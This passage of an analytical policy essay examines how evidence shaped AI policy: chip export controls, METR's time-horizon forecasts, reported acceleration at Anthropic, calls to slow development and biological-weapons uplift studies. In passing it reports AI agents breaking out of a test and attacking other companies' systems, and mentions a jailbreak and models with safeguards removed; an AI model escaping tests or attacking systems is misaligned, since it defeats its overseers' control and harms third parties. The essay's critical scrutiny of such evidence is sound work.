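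These estimates use different methods, so they don't establish that the gap has shrunk. They also exclude American companies' unreleased models and don't measure how many users each country can serve. The gap alone can't show which premise failed. If SemiAnalysis is right about the 1.5 gigawatts, China never faced the shortage that the forecast assumed, and compute may matter as much as Buchanan thought.

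### Is the delay worth its cost?

The controls have had drawbacks for the United States. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Excluding Nvidia from China also gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips, which The Business Times considers the strongest argument against the controls.

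Buchanan says a lead in compute only "buys us time", and that the US gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. He wants the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use it to adopt AI faster. An advocate of AI safety might instead want companies to use it for testing, though a three-month lead would not give them long to do it.

### Safety or national advantage?

The safety argument for chip controls is that they keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it, or slow its spread until precautions exist. The national advantage argument is that the US should have better AI than China. A reader can often tell the two apart by asking whether the reason would still apply if the developer were American. Someone using a model to build a biological weapon would still be a risk, while China taking the lead would not.

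In 2023, CNAS assessed the safety case for the controls and found them "too leaky" to reliably slow the spread of high-risk AI. It also warned that broad restrictions could erode US firms' dominance of the chip market, a dominance governments might later need to manage AI's dangers. A policy can therefore serve national advantage in the short run but weaken safety later.

Officials combined the two arguments most clearly in the diffusion rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from "malicious actors" and giving access to buyers who accept safety and security measures. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted in The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?*, said of America's lead in AI that it was "critical that we keep it that way".

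In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials call the restricted hardware "super intelligence" chips. The term comes from debates about AI that surpasses humans, but they justify the restrictions by citing US leadership and national security, and don't mention loss of control.

In June 2026 the administration used export controls for what looks like a safety reason. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted foreign access to Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, apparently because of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic took the model offline. Chinese companies could still use gaps in the rules to get chips for training their own models.

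## Capability measurements used as forecasts

A capability measurement records what particular models did on particular tasks. Legislators usually need a forecast, because the laws they pass will apply to models that nobody has built yet. The most widely used forecasts extend a trend from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In 2025 its researchers found that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. By August 2026 a think tank was telling US policymakers that AI "capabilities" were doubling at that rate. A year earlier, White House officials had claimed with as little qualification that events had disproved fears of rapid progress.

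To get from "models did this on these tasks" to "AI will be able to do that by this date", a forecaster has to assume that:

1. the tests measured today's models accurately;
2. each doubling on the scale is about as hard as the one before;
3. the trend will continue at the same rate;
4. the work in question resembles the test tasks;
5. the success rate in the tests would be good enough for that work.

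Anyone who uses the forecast to justify a rule also has to assume that the new ability will lead to the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, and 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. One of the easiest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one of the hardest is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

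The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, using more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total, and estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and they fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

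OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it had an estimated 50% chance of completing a task of that length. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter. If it was five times shorter for o3, the curve relating task length to success gives o3 an 80% chance on a 22-minute task and about a 23% chance on a task of just over seven hours.

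The researchers plotted each model's horizon against its release date, from GPT-2 in 2019 (two seconds) to o3 in 2025, and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the horizons together.

### An extrapolation by hand

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. The waiting time is:

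T = D × log₂(167 / h)

METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A horizon of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, or about 3.8 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach 167 hours 26.6 months after that release, in April 2028.

But the 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The doubling time is also uncertain, since Anthropic estimates that it has recently been four months.

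| Horizon in February 2026 | Month-long tasks if it doubles every seven months | Month-long tasks if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | January 2029 | October 2027 |
| 12 hours | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| 66 hours | November 2026 | July 2026 |

The dates span two and a half years, although they all start from one measurement of one model. They are also based on the assumption that 50% success is enough. A forecaster who required 80% success would have to add about 2.3 doublings, or 16 months at the slower rate.

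In 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the date at around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They said this "naive extrapolation" left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether the tests resembled real work.

### Doubts about the number

A 12-hour time horizon means that a model can replace 12 hours of human labour half the time, not that it can work alone for 12 hours. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors explained this in a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), adding that models usually finish much faster than people do. The author still believed the core results, but thought that many readers overstated how precise the measurements were and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support.

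The interval for Opus 4.6 was wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where its ability ended. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that a difference of one task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The later estimate of 12 hours probably reflects a correction that METR (2026) described in March, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Becker's colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Longer tasks would help, but Lee calculated that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off to do it.

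According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay on the benchmark, the test set also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in late 2024, so much of that tenfold gain was within the easier range. The gains since then have been above that range, which makes them harder to dismiss.

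Real work is usually messier than the tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have emphasized its results on more realistic tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", based on features such as changing conditions, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. They also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues. So a horizon measured against people who know the code well could be much shorter than the published one.

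Reliability is a separate problem. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) considers a simple model in which an AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task's length. Under that assumption, an AI with a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. The measured gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons is somewhat larger than the model predicts, so the model is a rough guide and may be optimistic.

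These criticisms weaken predictions of a particular date, or claims about a particular model, more than they weaken the claim that AI has been improving fast at this kind of task. If every horizon were ten times too long, the forecast date would be 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years at the seven-month rate.

### The seven months in policy writing

Readers almost immediately drew broader conclusions than the result supported. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that many people took the study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers was five years away. The study covered software and research tasks, and the essay presented it as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

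*AI 2027*, a scenario that a small forecasting group published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development by 2027. One of its forecasting methods used METR's time horizons, with doublings that become faster over time. Kwa's paper on these horizons thanks two of the scenario's five authors for comments on drafts. Some of the five privately expected the key events to happen later than 2027. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. He didn't commit to any policy as a result, so it is better evidence of what Weiss called enlightenment than of research deciding a policy.

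The 2026 International AI Safety Report, backed by a group of governments, was more careful, stating that AI agents could reliably complete some software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. METR's estimates for the best models at a 50% success rate were already several hours, so the report seems to have used a stricter rate.

News reports tended to repeat the rate of improvement without saying what had been measured. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) attributed to METR the finding that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. The doubling was in task length, which is not the same as how good a model is, and there is no agreed scale for measuring the latter.

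The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar change within a few days in August 2026. In the first of two articles on automated AI research, Fist and Khan wrote that software capabilities "seem to be doubling every 7 months" when measured by the time people need to do the same tasks. They cited METR and noted that an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. (Khan is the former CSET researcher whose 2019 paper recommended controls on chipmaking equipment.) In the second article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues described AI as superhuman at much of software development and cybersecurity, "with capabilities doubling every 7 and 5 months, respectively." That sentence leaves out "seem", the comparison with human task times and the 50% success rate.

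The seven-month doubling time was also an average since 2019. METR did not re-test the earliest models when it updated its tests in January 2026, so it calculated the long-run rate by combining new estimates with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 (METR, 2026). Recent progress had been faster than the average, so the seven-month figure, stated without qualification, was probably too slow.

In the first article, Fist and Khan also wrote that METR estimates that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The source appears to be a simplified model that METR (2026), in a February progress report, attributes to one of its researchers, and one researcher's model does not carry the same weight as an organisation's estimate.

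The recommendations hardly depend on these figures. Measures such as reporting incidents and giving the government more expertise were chosen to cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never arrived. Nearly all of the advice would still make sense if capabilities were doubling every 14 months.

Anthropic relied on the trend more heavily in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The essay opened its evidence with the length of tasks that models could "reliably complete on their own", which it said was doubling every four months. It explained only in a footnote that "reliably" meant half the time. It gave the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 without the interval. It also reported that METR had found a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, "could work for" at least 16 hours, repeating the misreading that METR had tried to correct in its January note.

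The essay's examples don't show the acceleration it describes. Its horizons for three Claude models, each about a year apart, are 4 minutes, an hour and a half, and 12 hours, a 22-fold gain in the first year and an eightfold gain in the second. Three models from one company are too few to show a slowdown either. The essay also uses other evidence, including the company's internal data, includes a scenario in which the trend stalls, and warns that lines of code overstate productivity. But Scientific American quotes unconvinced academics, including Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train".

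### Claims that progress had stalled

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller improvements than they had expected from their largest new models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. People soon shortened this to the claim that AI was "hitting a wall".

Later evidence supports Sutskever's narrower claim. OpenAI has since published a graph of its models' prediction error after pretraining, and thezvi noted that it shows little difference between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text. But the figures suggest that pretraining had levelled off for a while at one leading company. It started to improve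 again with GPT-5.3.

The broader claim was wrong, because developers had found another way to make progress by training models to reason. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. (This is compatible with the lack of a recent speed-up that Fist and Khan mentioned, since reasoning models first appeared in 2024.)

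GPT-5 disappointed many users when OpenAI released it in August 2025. In response, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong, because the leading models were close in performance and none was pulling ahead. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent human-level AI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved. The administration's AI plan, published a few weeks before GPT-5's release, had already recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. GPT-5 therefore cannot have caused that policy, but the officials could now use the model to defend it.

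The measurements available at the time didn't support the White House posts. By Lee's figures, the best time horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 3 hours for GPT-5 eight months later, doubling every 3.7 months, nearly twice as fast as the long-run trend. Similar results across companies show close competition, but the companies can all be improving quickly. GPT-5 was evidence against predictions of something much closer to human-level AI that summer, and *AI 2027* revised its forecasts later that year. Within a year of the White House posts, however, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked other companies' systems.

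In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei dismissed both the talk of AI "hitting a wall" and the excitement over each new breakthrough. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that behind both was a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities. Lockwood, who quotes the passage on his website, objects that this reinterprets scaling laws, much as people once reinterpreted Moore's law so that it would still hold. His objection has some merit, because the original scaling laws forecast a model's prediction error. If OpenAI's own figure for that error hardly moved for three years, people who describe a smooth increase must be talking about a different quantity.

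### METR's report on Anthropic

In November 2026, METR reported a doubling of speed at Anthropic, based on comparing October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was less precise, and thezvi quotes its researchers as saying they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

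METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current speed-up. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it but called that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

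Much of the case depends on unreleased models. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. He also estimated that a doubling of speed at this date was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and identify which findings depended on the hidden material, but it could not restore any of it. Outsiders therefore have to judge METR's credibility. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. It had also criticised Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) concluded that the automated-research section of an earlier company risk report did not adequately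 support its conclusion. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found in November that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development. METR could see this only because it had also read the private version.

These are reasons to take METR's finding seriously, but other researchers can't repeat the analysis. The news reports, think tanks and legislators that cite the doubling all rely on one investigation, much as the myositis papers relied on a few experiments from one laboratory. The report could also serve Anthropic's interests in opposite ways, since it appeared two weeks before the company sold shares to the public and while its chief executive was asking for regulation. Congress could solve part of the problem by demanding the full report, and thezvi supports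 a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed prediction error after pretraining as a common measure. He expressed it as perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model choosing among k equally likely tokens has a perplexity of k. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss used in the scaling laws.

Pachocki reported that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to a base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4o. He thought deep learning research could change just as suddenly.

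Perplexity supports only part of a capability forecast. Researchers may be able to predict how it will fall, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, noted that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. The same gap between prediction error and useful skill weakened the case for compute thresholds, because a limit set at 0.70, for example, would be precise but nobody would know what it prevented.

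Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because models divide text into tokens differently and the score depends on the test text. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model only because the model uses OpenAI's tokens and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Even so, outsiders can use a series of published scores to see whether one company's models are improving faster than before. They can't do this for Anthropic using METR's redacted report. Several people asked Anthropic to publish its own scores. As thezvi acknowledged, securities law may have made that risky until mid-December because of the share sale.

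### The calls to slow down

Employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) counts 1,224 signatures. The employees wrote that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that "it is hard to predict exactly how much" this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing it down, to be used, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), if a slowdown ever became necessary. The request was about as cautious as the evidence warranted, and it would still make sense if the acceleration turned out to be small.

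OpenAI also kept its qualifications when explaining a decision about its own models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the break-in at Hugging Face and "preliminary evidence" that OpenAI's next model, Astra, "may" have reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking ability. Pachocki went further in September, saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed "for much longer" (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

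Amodei's proposals became more demanding over the year. In June he called for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, with a compute threshold that capability tests would eventually replace, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September he asked companies to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he did so because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents might do. He also warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. His first reason depends on measurements of speed. Outsiders could investigate the attack, but the forecast of damage goes well beyond it.

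METR's report came too late to persuade the letter's signatories, or Amodei in September, though many of them could see their own companies' data. It was available by 30 November, when Amodei proposed a law that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The right length for such a wait depends on how much progress has sped up, which METR was trying to estimate. If progress is twice as fast as it was, a company covers in 60 to 90 days what used to take four to six months. Across METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 times, the wait equals about two and a half to nine months of progress at the old pace. A company would lose less progress than that, because other research could continue.

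Amodei still rejected a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Such a ban depends much less on how fast AI is improving. A limit on the pace of AI development requires someone to measure that pace, and in 2026 the companies it would restrain had the best measurements.

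## Biological weapons risk: what studies found and what policy took from them

In 2023, US officials began citing biological weapons as a reason to regulate AI, before anyone had published an experiment comparing people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet. Researchers have since run several such experiments. People can easily mistake a statistically insignificant result for proof that AI makes no difference, or a company's statement that it can't rule out that its model is dangerous for proof that it is.

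The experiments measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI than with other available tools. A chatbot that reveals dangerous information gives no uplift to someone who could have found it just as easily with a search engine, so a study of uplift needs a comparison group without AI. The result applies only to the task in the study. An attacker also has to obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and release a weapon. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) knew of no study that linked a chatbot's information to those later steps.

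### A classroom exercise and an executive order

Some of the most influential early evidence came from a class at MIT. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, gave three groups of three or four non-scientists an hour to ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named several viruses and described how a person might obtain them. The exercise could show that chatbots would discuss the subject and that their safeguards were weak. But every group had chatbots, so it couldn't show uplift, meaning whether people could do more with a chatbot than without one.

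The paper's abstract went further, saying the results suggest that once scientists have credibly identified viruses able to cause a pandemic, chatbots will put them within reach of almost anyone, trained or not. Only the methods section, at the end, explains that the study was a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records. The condition that scientists must first identify such viruses matters because the researchers doubted that any of the viruses the chatbots named would cause a pandemic. Peppin and colleagues criticise the exercise for lacking a comparison group, but they replace that condition with an ellipsis when they quote the sentence, which makes the claim look bolder than it was.

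The concern reached the government within months. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress in July 2023 that people could soon misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. Executive Order 14110, signed that October, included the much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions."

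The classroom exercise could not have justified the lower threshold, which applied to specialised biological models, not chatbots. Evidence about the specialised tools was thin too. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* reports that the National Academies concluded in 2025 that no available AI tool could design a completely new virus. That had changed by August 2026, when Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced 16 working viruses with AI-generated genomes, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The viruses infect bacteria, not humans, as RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out. The worry behind the threshold is therefore better founded now than it was in 2023, but President Trump had revoked the order before this evidence arrived.

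### Two studies from January 2024

The first published comparison came from RAND, an American think tank. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three researchers to act as attackers and write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

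Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The study had only 12 teams, so its estimate is imprecise. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. The study could therefore rule out a very large improvement in plans but not a modest one.

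The study had other limitations. One of the chatbots refused many detailed questions, so the study partly tested its safeguards. Mouton and colleagues also acknowledged that their participants might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, and that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists in that half had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. All participants answered written questions about five stages of making a biological threat, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used AI.

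On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI's team applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of tests. With 50 tests, for example, a result would need a p-value below 0.001. The team used the correction because researchers who run many tests will probably find a few apparent effects by luck. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if the team had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

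Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI itself recognized the problem. Such corrections guard against false alarms, but in a warning system, a missed threat may do far more harm than a false alarm. But researchers who drop a correction after seeing their data can find almost any result they expect. They can avoid both problems by naming one main outcome before the study begins.

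### How "not significant" became "no effect"

The RAND result lost its qualifications within about a week. Mouton and colleagues had found no statistically significant difference in the quality of plans. RAND wrote in its abstract that the chatbots "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, although the study covered only planning. In the title of its announcement, RAND wrote that current AI "Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk", and DailyAI repeated the title. After OpenAI's study appeared, a forum post said RAND had found that chatbots "have no effect on people's ability to make bioweapons". The post's title claimed that OpenAI had also found no effect of current LLMs on the viability of attacks, but OpenAI had written that GPT-4 may increase experts' access to information about biological threats.

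A commission that advises the US government on biotechnology also took a position that month. Peppin and colleagues quote it as concluding that "at this time" chatbots "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon", because they offered nothing beyond what was on the internet. The commission did limit its conclusion to the time of writing. But "significantly" can mislead, since a statistician uses it for an effect that chance probably doesn't explain, and most readers take it to mean "by much".

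### Open-weight models and the missing baseline

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it privately and train it to ignore its safeguards. The developer can't recall the copies. The risk of biological misuse therefore became a leading argument for restricting open-weight models.

A 2023 essay, *Propaganda or Science*, checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models. The best evidence was statements from Anthropic about data that no outsider could see. The other citations led back to a single experiment without a control group. The essay calls this an "illusion of evidence". This pattern closely resembles what Greenberg found among the myositis papers, where hundreds of citations depended on a few experiments.

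One reader agreed with the essay that controlled experiments were lacking, but thought it understated the case for risk in places. An experiment without a comparison group can't show whether a model is dangerous or safe.

Peppin and colleagues made the critics' case more formally in December 2024, citing four studies. The MIT exercise, the only one that did not compare AI use with internet use alone, reported potential uplift. RAND and OpenAI found no significant effect, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from an earlier model without enough detail to judge. Peppin and colleagues concluded that current models did not pose an immediate risk. This conclusion goes slightly beyond their evidence, because OpenAI had said its study could detect only very large effects.

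The studies were also less independent than they look. By Peppin's count, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in three of the four. Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024 and later graded Anthropic's 2025 trial. Several of the critics have interests too, having worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that release open-weight models.

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the report on open-weight models that the 2023 order had requested. The report assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and the internet. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to conclude that they would never be needed, and it recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act. This avoided treating the lack of evidence as proof of danger or of safety, but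 waiting carried its own risk, because a government that later changes its mind can't retrieve the models that developers released in the meantime.

### What stronger models changed

By 2025 the models had improved a lot. The nonprofit SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about problems in laboratory work. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that specialists averaged 22% on the parts they took, and that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help.

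The test compares models with experts working without AI, so the scores measure a model's relevant knowledge, not how much it helps people. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published with a new model in November 2026, likewise states that the test measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Novices who took the test with AI help scored only 28%, which suggests that much of the models' knowledge did not reach them.

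*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI did much better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet. Their accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5% for the internet-only group. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds, and the share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high. On one of the benchmarks, which required long answers about virology, the group with AI did no better (0.53, against 0.58 for the internet-only group).

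These results weaken the argument that controlled comparisons show no effect, and they make the earlier RAND study look dated. In 2025 RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The two RAND publications don't contradict each other, because they cover models roughly two years apart. But Brent and McKelvey argued from examples of what models could explain, which is weaker evidence of uplift than a controlled trial.

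### "Could not rule out" as a reason to act

Anthropic's policy reverses the usual burden of proof, so the company may have to add safeguards to a new model without having found it dangerous. It must add them unless it has determined that the model is well short of being able to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or use biological weapons.

In its documentation for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic described a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources. Others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The internet group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, so:

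uplift = 63% / 25% ≈ 2.5

Anthropic thought that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, at 2.53 by Anthropic's unrounded figures. But each of the two averages behind that ratio had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, though errors that large in both are unlikely. Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42%, and Anthropic released it without those safeguards.

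The trial had a proper comparison group, but it assessed written plans, which Anthropic called a much weaker proxy for the real world. Every participant made critical errors, with or without AI. Anthropic also considered other evidence, including outside experts' opinion that Opus 4 increased the risk in parts of the process. It gave little weight to the Virology Capabilities Test because even its previous model had beaten the experts on it.

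Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the new safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution. They included tighter security against theft of the model's weights and filters that block a narrow range of information about weapons. In the accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards and might remove them if it found that the model did not.

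By January 2026 the claim had become stronger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that by the company's measurements, models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant areas, and that this had led it to decide that Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards. He kept the qualifiers "may" and "perhaps", but if he was thinking of the 2025 trial, he was presenting a ratio between scores for written plans as a ratio between chances of success, and describing the safeguards as necessary when the company had only been unable to rule out that they were.

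Others kept the distinction. Hindustan Times wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "could no longer rule out" that their models would help people with little scientific background. California's expert report of June 2025, drawing on the companies' own reporting, stated that evidence of AI contributing to weapons risks from novices had grown since its March draft. This was fair, because a rise from 25% to 63% is evidence, though not proof. But it meant that state policy depended partly on tests the regulated companies had run on their own models.

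### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work as well as plan it. Most of the researchers worked for Active Site, a nonprofit, and the funders included an AI industry body. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, over 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

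The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, as did five of the 76 without it.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

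The result counts heavily against the large uplift that the forecasters expected. But too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to show that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Other outcomes suggested a modest benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. They designed this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less trust than the main outcome, but it is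 a better guide than the conclusion that AI had no effect.

Some features of the trial would have made AI look less useful than it might be to a real attacker. Participants had only four hours of training with AI and couldn't study outside the sessions. Other features would have made AI look more useful, or at least made the work easier for everyone. The laboratory was fully equipped, the researchers simplified some tasks, and nobody had to combine the steps into a single project.

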